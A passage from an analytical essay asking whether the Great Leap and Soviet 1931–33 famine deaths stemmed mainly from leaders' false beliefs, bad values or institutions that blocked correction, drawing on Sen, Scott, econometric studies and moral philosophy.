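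He went on to say that mass death from incompetence is terrible but solvable, because knowledge and technology keep improving, whereas bad values will still be there when people have far greater powers. This concedes much of the belief account. If bad agricultural theory really did cause the Great Leap deaths, better theory would have prevented tens of millions of them, provided someone with authority had been willing to listen.

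Althaus and his co-authors support the value account more firmly when they argue that the fanaticism came before the dictatorships. Lenin called for a bloody war of extermination in 1906 and declared Marxist doctrine all-powerful "because it is true" in 1913, years before he took power. The Bolsheviks therefore did not get these ideas from holding absolute power, though it may have changed them later.

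### Does the argument depend on a false belief?

Berlin's revolutionary wrongly believes that a perfect society is attainable. If someone had convinced Lenin that no such society was possible, he would have had no reason to sacrifice lives to build one. A defender of the belief account can therefore use Berlin's argument to say that a factual mistake caused the deaths, though a much bigger one than a wrong harvest figure.

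Berlin would deny that the mistake is factual, because he thought the great goods conflict "not only in practice, but even in theory". If he is right, better statistics could not have shown the leaders their mistake, although better philosophy might have. But his argument applies only to the most abstract part of what they believed. They also expected collective farms to prosper within a few years, which was an ordinary prediction, and by 1932 there was plenty of evidence against it.

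A better answer is that the false belief does not lead to killing on its own. Many religious people expect a perfect world and harm nobody to bring it about. A Bolshevik who was sure that communism was coming, but agreed with Popper that no generation may be sacrificed for another, would have refused to empty the seed barns. So the argument for killing needs both the mistaken hope and the willingness to kill for it, and removing either would have been enough to prevent the deaths. This gives the value account some support, but it does not show that values were the *main* cause.

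To get further, defenders of the value account have to rely on certainty. Freeman's prediction that his daughter would rise was a factual belief, and he saw it fail. His commitment led him to keep revising the prediction instead of giving it up. If the leaders' hopes for collective farming survived bad harvests in the same way, then calling the false belief the cause is misleading, because correcting it would only have led to another. I think this is the most convincing form of the value account, but it also needs the most historical evidence, since many people hold false beliefs about farming simply because someone they trusted told them so.

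### What the value account predicts

We would expect leaders with the values Berlin describes to continue their policy after they learn of the deaths. They need not want the deaths, only see them as a harm that their goal justifies. They would continue even when they could save lives without giving up much, for instance by stopping grain exports or opening a state reserve. The best evidence for this explanation is therefore a case in which a leader clearly believed the report of deaths, could have taken such a measure, and didn't.

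A leader too certain to doubt the doctrine will explain away reports that contradict it, blame saboteurs, and find a new explanation when the old one fails. An honestly misinformed leader may look the same at first, but he should give way as reports accumulate from people he trusts. He also has some interest in getting more reports, while a leader protecting a conviction punishes the people who bring them.

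The accounts also differ about who dies. If leaders valued some lives less than others, we would expect them to have sent relief first to the people they cared about or needed, even when they knew others were hungrier. A mistake about the size of the harvest would not produce that pattern, although a mistaken belief that the hungry were hiding grain might.

A change of policy does not by itself refute the value account. When the Politburo lowered Ukraine's grain target in January 1933, it may have acted out of mercy. But a leader who cared only about industry would also have lowered a target that nobody could meet, and he would have needed enough peasants alive in the spring to sow the next crop.

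## The case that unchecked power stopped errors from being corrected

Stalin may have dismissed Terekhov's report of famine in the Kharkov region because he disbelieved it, or because he put grain collection first. On the institutional account, it matters more that nobody could overrule him. No Soviet newspaper could print what Terekhov knew, no opposition party could demand an inquiry, and no voter could remove Stalin for ignoring the famine. Every country has some politicians who are badly wrong and some who are ruthless, but defenders of this account think that millions die only where nobody else can stop them.

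### Famine and the free press

The economist Amartya Sen gave the best-known version of the argument. In *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999), he says that no independent democracy with a relatively free press has ever had a substantial famine. A free press tells the government early that people are going hungry, and it tells voters too. Elections then give ministers a reason to act, even if they care only about keeping their jobs. *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention* (Myhrvold-Hanssen, 2003) quotes Sen's view that famines are easy to prevent, and that a government facing elections and open criticism "cannot help but make such an effort".

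India's history fits the claim. The Bengal famine of 1943 came four years before independence, and the many famines under British rule stopped abruptly once India became a democracy. Britain had elections and free newspapers throughout, but the Indians who starved could not vote its government out. Sen contrasted India with China, which did better in many economic fields but still had the Great Leap famine. In ThePrint's account of the comparison, China had no opposition parties, free press or parliament open to dissent, so for three years the government faced no pressure to change its policies.

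The usual counterexample is the famine of 1966–67 in the Indian state of Bihar, which happened in a democracy and was widely publicized. The World Peace Foundation's *Famine in the Dark* (2025) compares freedom of expression with famine in several countries and finds a clear link for the deadliest famines, but Bihar is an exception. One explanation, from the political scientists Thomas Plümper and Eric Neumayer, is that the government did little because the people affected were few and had little political influence. Their *Famine mortality, rational political inactivity, and international food aid* (2009) argues that doing nothing can be politically rational for any government, and that famine deaths are possible in democracies but likely to be lower than in autocracies.

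If they are right, publicity helps the hungry only when the government needs their support. Sen's claim also covers only "substantial" famines, and whether Bihar had one is debatable. Democracies have usually been richer than dictatorships, too, and wealth makes famine less likely under any government. Even so, no democracy has had a famine nearly as large as China's.

### Scott's four conditions

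Sen's argument is mostly about why governments relieve famines. The political scientist James C. Scott asked why states cause disasters while trying to improve people's lives. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), he argued that the worst cases combine four conditions:

1. The state has made society "legible", which means that officials have sorted people, land and crops into simple categories that they can count and rearrange.
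2. Its leaders hold a "high-modernist" ideology, an excessive confidence that they can redesign society and nature on scientific lines.
3. The state is authoritarian, and is willing and able to use force to carry out the design.
4. Civil society is too weak to resist, often because of war, revolution or economic collapse.

China met all four conditions in 1958. That year the government extended household registration to the countryside, which tied peasants to their villages, and the new communes gave party officials control of the peasants' meals. Scott later wrote, in a London Review of Books review of several histories of the famine, that Mao's ideas about communes and the family were hardly remarkable, since thousands of communists, socialists and anarchists around the world shared them. In his view, the ideas became potentially lethal only when a leader with near-dictatorial power decided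 to impose them on people who resisted.

Scott's theory is only partly about institutions. High modernism is largely a set of beliefs about what planning can achieve, similar to those Hayek attacked, and a willingness to use force is a value. But Scott thought neither was enough to cause disaster unless the state had the power to act and the population was unable to refuse.

### A procurement system that could not adjust

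Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, tried to measure how many deaths came from the design of grain procurement. They calculated that after the state took its share of the 1959 harvest, rural China kept enough to provide about 2,300 calories per person per day. They estimated that people needed about 1,870 calories for heavy labour and healthy child growth, and about 800 to stay alive. If these figures are right, the countryside as a whole had enough food, and people starved because some places had far less than others.

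They then compared harvests with deaths in 19 provinces from 1953 to 1982. Officials had exaggerated the harvests of the Great Leap, so Meng and colleagues estimated them from rainfall, temperature, land, growing conditions and the number of rural people, based on how these affected output in ordinary years. Provinces that grew more grain per head had about the same death rates as the others in ordinary years, but higher ones during the famine. In the famine years, a province with 10 per cent more grain per head had a little over 1 per cent more deaths.

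Meng and colleagues found the same pattern in 511 counties by counting the survivors from each birth year in the 1990 census, which Mao's officials could not have falsified. Counties with better conditions for growing grain had fewer survivors born in the years around the famine. If people had starved where the least food grew, these counties would have had more survivors.

They argue that the state fixed each area's deliveries in advance, based on past harvests, and took a larger share from productive areas. It often needed more than a year to find out what an area had produced. They illustrate this with an imaginary country that has two farming regions and a city, each of which needs 100 tonnes of food. The harvest is normal in four years out of five and 20 per cent lower in the fifth.

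| Tonnes of food | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest | 250 | 170 | 0 |
| Bad harvest | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Fixed transfer | gives 106 | gives 29 | receives 134 |
| Left to eat in a normal year | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Left to eat in a bad year | 94 | 107 | 134 |

In the bad year the country grows 336 tonnes, more than the 300 it needs, but Region A, which has the best land, goes hungry. The planner knows the exact odds of a bad harvest and sets the deliveries so that everyone can expect the same amount of food. People can therefore starve under this system without a cruel planner or a mistaken forecast.

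To test this on the real provinces, Meng and colleagues estimated what planners would have expected each province to produce, by taking its output from two years earlier and adding growth at its recent rate. They then subtracted the actual harvest to get the shortfall. Death rates rose where the shortfall was large. Where there was none, their model predicts about 10.3 deaths per 1,000 people, close to the average just before the famine. They attribute 32 to 43 per cent of the famine deaths to the procurement system.

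This leaves more than half the deaths to other causes. Meng and colleagues also cannot separate the effect of taking too much grain from the effect of sending relief too late, and their sample leaves out Sichuan, one of the worst-hit provinces. The estimate of how much food the villages kept may also be too high. *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) uses county records to show that farmers kept on average less than 165 kilograms of grain a year during the famine. That is at most about 1,600 calories a day, so people would have starved even with much less inequality.

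Meng and colleagues also tested several measures of political zeal, such as the share of people who ate in communal canteens, and found that they explained much less than productivity did. But comparing provinces can reveal only causes that differ between them, so it would miss any rise in the death rate that Beijing's demands caused everywhere. Beijing did demand more, and in the provinces they studied the state's share of the grain rose from 15 per cent in 1957 to 24 per cent in 1959, after the harvest had fallen. An inflexible system can explain why the state failed to lower its demands in a bad year, but not why it raised them so far.

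### Ambition and fear among officials

Provincial leaders had some say in how hard to press the villages. Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, asked whether career prospects influenced these leaders' decisions. Some were full members of the party's Central Committee, while others were only alternates. Alternates had more to gain from impressing Mao, because promotion to full membership brought much greater privileges, status and power, whereas full members had little chance of rising further, into the Politburo.

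Kung and Chen found that excessive procurement was about 3 per cent higher in provinces led by alternate members, and associated this difference with about 1.1 extra deaths per 1,000 people. They reported that a leader's rank alone could explain almost 17 per cent of the excess death rate, and concluded that career incentives mattered more than ideology or personality.

However, in 2023 the editors of the American Political Science Review, which published the article, warned that it may contain errors that make its core findings unreliable. They mentioned inaccurate descriptions of some of the statistical models and mistakes in compiling or calculating the indicators. The authors say the original data are unavailable, so nobody can check the results against them. *The Emperor Strikes Back* (2014), a later article by Kung, compared officials ranked just above and just below the line between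 full and alternate membership, and found a difference in procurement three times as large. The editors list it as one of two articles that discuss the errors. The link between rank and procurement is plausible, but it needs confirmation from data that other researchers can examine.

There is better evidence that officials acted out of fear. The Anti-Rightist Campaign, launched in 1957, punished nearly half a million people, many of whom had criticised the party's policies. The researchers He and Wu found victim counts for 1,389 counties in local histories. Counties that had purged more people were more likely to exaggerate their harvests and to leave farmers with too little grain. An increase from 55 to 226 victims was associated with a rise in the famine-year death rate from about 26 to 28 per 1,000. The effect is modest, and about a third of the counties have no figures, partly because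 censors often removed them. But it fits what happened next. Officials who had announced enormous harvests received higher quotas to match, and when they could not fill them, they accused the farmers of hiding grain.

### Letters that never arrived

Villagers and some officials tried to report the famine. The historian Zhou Xun collected documents about it from Chinese archives and published 121 of them in *The Great Famine in China, 1958-1962*. Thomas Bernstein (2013), reviewing the book, says they include six cases in which local authorities intercepted letters to Mao, the Central Committee or provincial leaders.

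In Guizhou, a county party secretary ordered the police to withhold 100 letters. One was addressed to Mao from an official in the propaganda department, who reported mass starvation and said that harvests were being exaggerated. The authorities publicly humiliated him and sent him to hard labour. In Sichuan, a villager wrote to "higher authorities" begging them to save people's lives, because the local party secretary had confiscated all the peasants' rations. The secretary found out who wrote the letter, forged evidence against him and had him savagely beaten. By April 1960, 128 peasants in that unit of the commune had died of hunger. In Shizhu County, also in Sichuan, officials blocked so many complaints that some villagers walked to other counties to post their letters. According to Scott's review, the local party in Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan where about a million people died, had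 the post office hold back more than 12,000 letters asking for help.

These officials knew that people were starving, so ignorance does not explain their actions. They had reason to fear punishment from their superiors if the truth came out, and nothing to fear from the villagers. One commune secretary in Shizhu announced that any official who refused to take part in beatings was a "rightist". In 1959 and 1960 the party gave that label to 3.65 million officials, and it later admitted that 70 per cent of the cases were wrong.

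The documents have a bias, though, because about two-thirds date from 1961 and 1962, after Mao had ordered investigations and blamed lower-level officials for the famine. The investigators therefore had a motive to find that local officials had kept the truth from Beijing. The letters are good evidence of what happened to people who complained, but much weaker evidence that the leaders knew nothing, since some reports did reach them.

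### One ideology, different death rates

China's death rate rose from 10.8 per 1,000 in 1957, before the famine, to 25.4 in 1960. That year it was 68.6 in Anhui but only 12.3 in Shaanxi. Both provinces had the same ruling party and official doctrine, and people in both read the same claims about miraculous harvests. A false belief or ruthless value that everyone in the party shared cannot explain why Anhui's death rate was more than five times Shaanxi's.

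Local differences in how the system worked can explain at least some of the variation in the famine's severity. Liu and Zhou (2019), in *Radical Target Setting and China's Great Famine*, found that higher targets for grain yields led to more excessive procurement and more severe famine. Beijing had assigned these unrealistic targets to most counties according to their location. According to History Today's *Famine Within Reach*, the trade ministry told officials to take grain only where moving it would cost no more than half its value, and the historian Anthony Garnaut found that death rates were disproportionately high near railways and canals as a result. In his review, Scott cites Chen Yixin's comparison of three villages in Anhui, which suggests that officials with strong ties to the peasants did more to limit the deaths than outsiders who wanted to please their superiors.

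Garnaut suggests that economic geography strongly influenced how radical local leaders became. This weakens one possible defense of the value account, which is that some provincial leaders were simply more fanatical than others. Sen's argument does not explain the differences between provinces, because Shaanxi had no more press freedom than Anhui. The contrast supports the more specific claim that procurement rules, transport and the pressures on local officials determined where people died, but it does much less to explain why so many died in the country as a whole.

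### Why the leaders kept the system

The leaders built these institutions themselves, so their beliefs and values may still be the underlying cause. They had an understandable reason to set fixed procurement targets. Local officials had often under-reported harvests to protect their neighbours or to keep grain for themselves. Fixed targets would reduce the gain from lying, because the state would take the same amount whatever officials reported. A well-meaning planner might choose such a system and underestimate the danger of a bad harvest.

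The suppression of criticism is harder to explain as an honest mistake. Mao invited people to criticise the party, then punished them for it soon afterwards in the Anti-Rightist Campaign. According to Meng and colleagues, he also cut the meetings of the Standing Committee, the small group that made almost all decisions about procurement, from twice a week to six times a year. He may have believed his critics were enemies of the revolution, or wanted obedience whether or not they were.

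After the famine, the party reduced procurement from almost 30 per cent of the harvest at the peak to about 10 per cent by 1965, so it had learned that taking too much grain was dangerous. It could also have learned what happens when officials are afraid to report the truth. Yet it kept the controls that had helped to hide the error. It restricted news of the famine, minimised the number of deaths and told the public to blame bad weather and corrupt officials. This suggests that the leaders valued their hold on power more than protection against further mistakes, although they may also have been certain that open criticism would destroy the revolution.

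China has had no famine on that scale since, despite remaining a one-party state. So unchecked power is not enough to cause a famine, since leaders also have to demand too much grain. But when China's leaders did, the people who objected could not make them stop. The defence minister, Peng Dehuai, raised concerns in July 1959, before the worst of the deaths, and Mao purged him.

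## How to tell a mistaken belief from a bad value

We can't tell what Mao was thinking from his purge of Peng Dehuai alone. He may have thought Peng had his facts wrong. He may have been so sure of the communes that no report could have changed his mind, or he may have believed Peng and decided that the deaths were worth it. In each case Peng would have lost his post and the policy would have continued.

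Economists have the same problem when they study discrimination. An employer who offers one group lower wages may dislike the group or think its members are worse at the job. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019) show in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* that many combinations of belief and dislike would produce the same offers. In their experiment, people acting as employers read short profiles of workers who had answered a set of questions, and offered Americans less than Indians. The two groups had done equally well. A researcher who assumed that the employers knew this would have concluded that they disliked Americans. But Bohren and colleagues also asked the employers how well they expected each group to do, and they wrongly expected Americans to do much worse. When they learned the true averages, they changed their offers accordingly.

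Bohren and colleagues propose this as a general way to separate mistakes from dislike. People who are only mistaken should behave differently once they have credible information, whereas people whose mistaken belief hides a dislike probably won't. The correction test relies on the same idea, but uses the accurate reports that reached leaders at the time instead of information from experimenters.

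### Four faults and the evidence for each

A leader who causes mass deaths may hold a false belief, be too certain to accept correction, place little value on the victims' lives, or want the victims to die. He may have more than one of these faults, or different faults towards different groups.

A leader whose only fault is a false belief should change course when he learns the truth, and until then he should behave in private as he does in public. His private letters should give the same harvest figure as his speeches, and he should take risks that make sense only if the figure is right, such as promising foreign buyers grain he doesn't have.

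Certainty is harder to detect, because a reasonable person also dismisses some reports. A minister who has read twenty accounts of a good harvest should doubt the first letter reporting a famine. Certainty becomes the better explanation for his doubt when reports of famine come from people who don't know one another, including officials he appointed, and he finds a separate reason to reject each one.

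A leader shows low regard for the victims if he knows they are dying and still refuses them relief he could easily provide. The best evidence that he knows is a private admission that the famine is real. If he also releases grain for hungry soldiers but not for hungrier peasants, he evidently understands that hungry people need food.

Someone who wants the deaths will give something up to bring them about. An indifferent leader might let a foreign charity feed the starving at its own expense, but a leader who wanted them dead would turn it away. He would also keep pressing his victims after they had handed over everything he demanded. Even this evidence can mislead, because a government may also refuse aid to hide a famine, or stop people from leaving a starving region because it needs them to bring in the next harvest.

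David Marcus (2003), in *Famine Crimes in International Law*, graded governments on a similar scale, from incompetence through indifference and recklessness to deliberately using hunger to exterminate people. He wanted international law to treat recklessness and intent as crimes. According to the World Peace Foundation's *Social theory of genocidal starvation* (2025), political scientists took up his scheme more than lawyers did. Marcus calls officials reckless if they ignore evidence that their own policies are starving people. That includes both officials who are too certain to believe the evidence and those who believe it and don't care. The difference may not matter to a prosecutor, but it matters when asking whether better reasoning would have saved lives.

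### When a goal seems worth the deaths

Some simple arithmetic shows how beliefs and values combine. Suppose a leader has to decide whether to continue a deadly policy. As in the example of future-bias, *p* is the chance of success and *B* the value he puts on the goal, measured in lives. Let *D* be the number of people who will die if he continues, leaving out those who have died already, and *w* the weight he gives to each of those deaths. If he counts a victim's life the same as any other, *w* is 1. If ten peasants matter to him as much as one citizen of the future society, *w* is 0.1. He continues if

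*p* × *B* > *w* × *D*

Dividing both sides by *B* gives the threshold, *p\**, which is the chance of success above which he will continue:

*p\** = *wD* / *B*

In this formula, *p* and *D* are factual beliefs, while *B* and *w* are values. The table shows what the leader would do if the true chance of success were 5 per cent and he knew it.

| Value of the goal (*B*) | Deaths (*D*) | Weight (*w*) | Threshold (*p\**) | Decision at 5% |
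|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million lives | 1 million | 1 | 1% | continue |
| 100 million lives | 30 million | 1 | 30% | stop |
| 100 million lives | 30 million | 0.1 | 3% | continue |
| 10 billion lives | 30 million | 1 | 0.3% | continue |

The belief account describes a leader who values the goal at 100 million lives, gives full weight to every death and faces 30 million deaths. By his own values, continuing is justified only if the chance of success is above 30 per cent. He might continue because he wrongly thinks the chance is 50 per cent, or that only a million people will die. He will stop if he learns the truth about both. But if he counts each victim as a tenth of a life, his threshold falls to 3 per cent, and learning the truth won't stop him.

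A leader who values the goal at 10 billion lives would continue unless he was more than 99.7 per cent sure of failing. He might reach that figure by counting every future generation, as Berlin's revolutionary does. He gives each victim full weight, so he doesn't despise them. If Berlin was right that a perfect society is impossible, the true chance of success is zero and the leader ought to stop, but very few people are more than 99.7 per cent sure of anything in political philosophy.

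If a leader is certain, *p* in the formula stays at, say, 90 per cent whatever the evidence. If he wants the deaths, *w* is negative, so he continues even if he has no chance of reaching the goal.

Some people refuse to make this comparison. A leader with a firm rule against killing would stop at any value of *p*, even if he wrongly believed that success was certain. The rule can prevent a famine only if it covers taking food from people who will starve without it, and only if he knows that they are starving. A leader who believes that *D* is zero can break such a rule without realising it.

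No leader worked with figures like these, and the formula leaves out alternative policies. If a gentler policy had a 4 per cent chance of reaching the same goal without deaths, the deadly one would raise the chance by only one percentage point. For a goal worth 100 million lives, that extra point is worth one million lives, so a leader who gave full weight to every death shouldn't accept 30 million deaths for it. Leaders who never looked for a gentler policy may have made a mistake, or they may have seen no need to look.

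It can also be hard to tell whether a leader values the goal enormously or values the victims too little. Only the ratio of *w* to *B* affects the threshold, so dividing *w* by a hundred has the same effect as multiplying *B* by a hundred. Suppose that pausing grain exports would save a million people and lower the chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point. A leader who values the goal at 100 million lives gives up the equivalent of 100,000 lives by pausing. If he refuses, he must value each victim at less than a tenth of a life. But a leader who values the goal at 10 billion lives gives up the equivalent of ten million, so he could refuse while giving every victim full weight. If he pauses exports to save townspeople but not to save the same number of peasants, and each pause would lower the chance of success by the same amount, *B* can't explain the difference, so he must value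 peasants' lives less.

### When suspicion seems enough

Similar reasoning applies to executions. Let *P* be the probability that a suspect is guilty, L(false) the harm of punishing an innocent person, and L(miss) the harm of letting a guilty one go. Punishing the suspect has an expected cost of (1 − *P*) × L(false), and releasing him has an expected cost of *P* × L(miss). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* explains how legal theorists use this comparison to set a standard of proof. A court that wants to minimise the expected harm should punish if

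*P* > L(false) / (L(false) + L(miss))

The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, a court has to be more than 10/11, or about 91 per cent, sure of guilt to convict.

Volokh (1997), in *n Guilty Men*, collected dozens of versions of the maxim, with numbers from one to several thousand, and a few that reverse it. Feliks Dzerzhinsky, who founded the Soviet secret police, reportedly preferred to execute ten innocent men rather than leave one guilty man alive. Nikolai Yezhov, who took over the secret police in 1936, reportedly said much the same about spies. Volokh found both remarks second-hand, in a German newspaper and a popular history, so they are weak evidence of what either man said. Taken literally, the remarks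 lower the threshold to 1/11, or about 9 per cent. A suspect with an even chance of being guilty would go free under Blackstone's rule and die under Dzerzhinsky's, even if the two men agreed on all the facts of the case.

But if there is one real spy among every thousand suspects, and the police know nothing more about any of them, each suspect has a 0.1 per cent chance of being guilty, far below 9 per cent. Shooting them all would kill 999 innocent people to catch one spy, about a hundred times as many as Yezhov's slogan allows. To justify the shootings, even someone with Yezhov's declared values would need to believe that more than ninety of the thousand were spies. So the values explain the killing only when combined with a false belief about how common spies are or how well the police can recognise them.

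According to the Cato Institute's *Blackstone's Ratio*, communists in the Chinese province of Jiangxi in the 1930s were willing to kill a hundred innocent people rather than let one guilty person go free. A leader who applied that ratio would shoot anyone with more than about a 1 per cent chance of being a spy, but these suspects each had only a 0.1 per cent chance. His values alone would lead him to shoot them only if he thought missing one spy was worse than executing 999 innocent people. A leader who gave no weight to innocent lives would easily meet that condition, because he would shoot anyone who had any chance of being a spy.

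However, we can't infer the threshold from the number of innocent victims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a threshold doesn't determine the ratio of mistakes a court will actually make. Suppose interrogators beat a confession out of every prisoner and sincerely believe confessions are 95 per cent reliable. They would satisfy Blackstone's rule even if almost everyone they shot was innocent. We learn more by asking whether they ever checked a confession and what they did when one turned out to be false.

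### Why shares of blame mislead

The deaths can't be divided into a percentage caused by false beliefs and a percentage caused by bad values if most of them required both. Suppose, using invented figures, that 30 million people die under a leader with both faults. With only the false beliefs, 5 million would have died; with only the bad values, 3 million; and with neither, nobody. Correcting the leader's beliefs would therefore prevent 27 million deaths, and correcting his values instead would prevent 25 million. These add up to 52 million, far more than the 30 million who died.

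The total is too large because it counts many people twice. At least 22 million of them would have survived if the leader had had only one of the two faults. Defenders of the belief account could therefore truthfully attribute 90 per cent of the deaths to false beliefs, even though defenders of the value account could truthfully attribute 83 per cent to values.

Epidemiologists worked this out while studying disease. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) gives an example with invented rates of head and neck cancer. Among people who both smoke and drink, the rate is 12 cases per 100,000 a year. It would be 3 if they didn't smoke and 4 if they didn't drink, so smoking accounts for 75 per cent of the cases and alcohol for 67 per cent. *On causal and preventive interdependence* (Pearce and Greenland, 2023) uses a similar example in which 35 people exposed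 to both asbestos and tobacco smoke develop lung cancer. Removing the smoking would prevent 30 of the cases, and removing the asbestos would prevent 25.

Rothman and Greenland also point out that there is no upper limit to the sum of the shares of a disease attributed to different causes, because each case can have several causes. In the 1970s, government scientists in the United States suggested that exposure at work caused as much as 40 per cent of cancer. Critics mistakenly objected that much less than 40 per cent was left after adding up the shares due to smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes. Historians could easily make the same mistake about famine deaths. Meng and colleagues attribute a share of China's famine deaths to the procurement system, but that doesn't limit the share due to Mao's beliefs and values to the remainder. People who died because of the system might have survived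 under a leader who lowered the quotas in time.

Which cause looks like the main one also depends on what we compare. Some breeds of chicken develop yellow legs, but only if they eat yellow corn. Rothman and Greenland imagine a farmer who feeds yellow corn to several breeds, sees yellow legs in only one, and concludes that the colour is inherited. Another farmer keeps only that breed, feeds yellow corn to some birds and white corn to others, and concludes that diet is the cause. Similarly, a historian who compares Mao with a gentler leader who believed the same agricultural theories will conclude that values caused the famine, while one who compares him with an equally ruthless leader who had better agronomists will blame the theories. Both are right about their own comparison, so it is more useful to ask how many deaths would have been prevented by correcting Mao's values, and how many by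 correcting his theories.

### Beliefs mixed with values

The formulas separate beliefs from values, but people don't always do so. The phrase "class enemy", like "kulak", both describes a man and condemns him. An official who learns that a man owned a mill may call him a class enemy and feel that he has only reported a fact, although he has also decided what may happen to the man.

One way to tell a mistaken belief from a bad value is to replace a label such as "kulak" with a plain description of the person. Suppose officials discover that a man on their list of kulaks owns one goat and has never hired anybody. If they cross him off, the factual claim mattered to them. If they reply that he has the outlook of a kulak, they are changing the description to keep the condemnation. Another peasant may really have owned three cows and opposed the collective farm. In his case there is no factual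 error to correct, only the judgement that such people may be deported. But many people who used these labels probably had no separate opinions about what a kulak did and what he deserved, and we have no way to test which came first.

People also believe what suits them. Elizabeth Harman (2019), in *Ethics is Hard! What Follows?*, describes a belief as the result of motivated ignorance when a person holds it because she wanted it to be true, because it was better for her if it was, or because she didn't want to face its being false. The grain collector who needs to think that the villagers have hidden food may believe it for all three reasons. A common sign is a double standard of evidence. He accepts an informer's word that there is a pit behind the barn, but demands proof from the family who say there isn't.

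The correction test is hard to apply to such beliefs, because the values that produced one false belief may soon produce another. If someone shows the collector that the pit is empty, he may decide that the family moved the grain to the forest. Correcting him once would then save very few lives, and the correction would last only if he stopped needing the excuse. In that case his values are the deeper cause, even though he sincerely believes the grain is hidden.

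A leader can also choose not to find out how many people his policy will kill. Suppose he values his goal at 100 million lives and correctly gives it a 5 per cent chance, so continuing is worth 5 million lives to him. He thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that continuing will kill one million people and a 10 per cent chance that it will kill 30 million. The expected number of deaths is 3.9 million, so he continues. Someone offers him a free and reliable report on which figure is right. If he gives full weight to every death, he should want to read it. There is a 10 per cent chance that it will lead him to stop, which would save 30 million people but give up a chance of success that he values at 5 million lives, so the report is worth an average of 2.5 million lives to him. But if he counts each victim as a tenth of a life, even 30 million deaths count as only 3 million, so he has no reason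 to read the report because he will continue whichever figure is right.

So refusing to look is often evidence of what a leader values. It isn't conclusive, because a leader who is certain that nobody is starving will also think reports of starvation are a waste of time. If he also punishes the people who write them, he probably suspects that the reports are true, though he may sincerely believe the writers are enemies.

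### Blame and causation

Whether a false belief caused the deaths is a separate question from whether it excuses the leader. Harman describes a woman, Anne, who gives her sick husband what she has every reason to think is medicine. It is poison, and he dies. Almost everyone agrees that Anne isn't to blame. She didn't know she was poisoning him, and she didn't know she was doing wrong, but Harman thinks the first fact is enough to explain why she is blameless. If so, Anne's case gives us no reason to excuse people who know what they are doing and sincerely think it is right.

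Harman's example of such a person is a Mafia member who kills a shopkeeper for refusing to pay protection money. He has thought about morality and believes that loyalty to his Mafia family requires the killing. Harman still blames him, because he knows he is killing an innocent man and doesn't care enough about that. On her view, people are to blame when they act wrongly because they care too little about what really matters, even if they want to do right. An official who searched a barn because he thought it was full would resemble Anne, while one who knew it was empty and put the delivery plan first would resemble the Mafia killer.

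Other philosophers, including Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman, think moral ignorance can excuse. As Harman presents the argument, someone who has thought responsibly about morality and still gets it wrong isn't to blame for the mistake, and so isn't to blame for acting on it. It is also bad luck to grow up among people who teach you to think that way, as Kopelev's generation did. Harman agrees, but replies that people can be blameworthy partly through bad luck, like a drunk driver who hits a child who happened to be on the road. She adds that ordinary life gives everyone plenty of evidence about right and wrong. Her argument depends heavily on how we react to the Mafia killer, though, and a reader who pities a man raised from birth in a Mafia family may not be convinced.

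Factual ignorance has limits as an excuse too. In Harman (2019), *Moral Testimony Goes Only So Far*, Anne spoons poison into a friend's coffee, thinking it is sugar, and the friend dies. In one version, her roommate had tried to warn her the day before about a new rat poison that looked just like sugar, but Anne hadn't bothered to listen. In that version, Anne may well be to blame for the death. After dismissing Terekhov's warning, Stalin may still have believed that there was no famine, but he had much less right to believe it.

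Even so, the careless Anne killed her friend because of a false belief, and she would have put down the spoon if she had listened. Her guilt doesn't show that she wanted to kill. Conversely, an official with no power over a village's grain might take pleasure in its starvation. He would deserve blame for his attitude, but a kinder man in his post would have saved nobody.

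## The Soviet famine of 1931–33: what the leaders believed and what they accepted

The longest argument about what Stalin knew and wanted during the famine is between Davies and Wheatcroft, who wrote *The Years of Hunger*, and the economist Michael Ellman. Davies and Wheatcroft concluded that the government caused the famine through mistaken and brutal policies but never intended to starve the peasants. Ellman replied in 2005 that Stalin had also used hunger as a weapon against some of them. Davies and Wheatcroft responded in 2006 and Ellman in 2007, but neither side changed its position on the main point.

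Ellman agrees with Davies and Wheatcroft on more than the tone of their debate suggests. He accepts that Stalin had no plan to starve anybody when he launched collectivisation, and that the leaders' ignorance of farming caused much of the damage. He also thinks good harvests in 1931 and 1932 would have prevented the famine, except perhaps among Kazakh herders. Davies and Wheatcroft accept that Stalin cared more about industry than about peasants' lives. They and Ellman disagree mostly about the winter of 1932–33, when the harvest had failed and the leaders had to decide who would go without food.

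### What the leaders got wrong

The leaders expected tractors to replace horses within a few years, so they worried too little about losing the horses. Peasants who had to hand their animals over to a collective farm often slaughtered and ate them first, or stopped looking after them. Markevich and colleagues report that between 1929 and 1932 the number of horses fell by 42 per cent and cattle by 40 per cent. Horses pulled the ploughs and cattle supplied manure, and in earlier bad years families had survived by eating their livestock.

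The leaders also thought most peasants would support the collective farms and only a small number of kulaks would resist. According to Davies and Wheatcroft, they believed farming could grow rapidly only if they persecuted the kulaks. As late as the summer of 1931, Stalin expected a record harvest that would allow the state to collectivize livestock and quickly raise the output of meat and milk. Instead there was a drought. Markevich and colleagues estimate that Ukraine's grain harvest fell from 23.2 million tonnes in 1930 to 16.8 million in 1931 and 9.1 million in 1932. During the 1932 harvest, Stalin still maintained that the country was producing more grain than the year before. Viktor Danilov and Ilya Zelenin, two leading Russian historians of the peasantry, were repeating this mistake decades later.

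Stalin seems to have been sincere about most of this. He was as optimistic in private as in public, and his government made plans that only a good harvest could justify, such as exporting 6.2 million tonnes of grain from the 1932 crop. The crop may also have been hard to judge. In *Counter-Reply to Naumenko on the Soviet Famine in Ukraine in 1933*, Tauger (2024) cites an archival report that rust, a fungal disease, had infested almost all of Ukraine, and argues that Soviet officials did not understand such diseases. Rust shrivels the grain but can leave a field looking healthy from a distance, so even an official who inspected the wheat might have overestimated the harvest.

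### Chayanov and Bukharin

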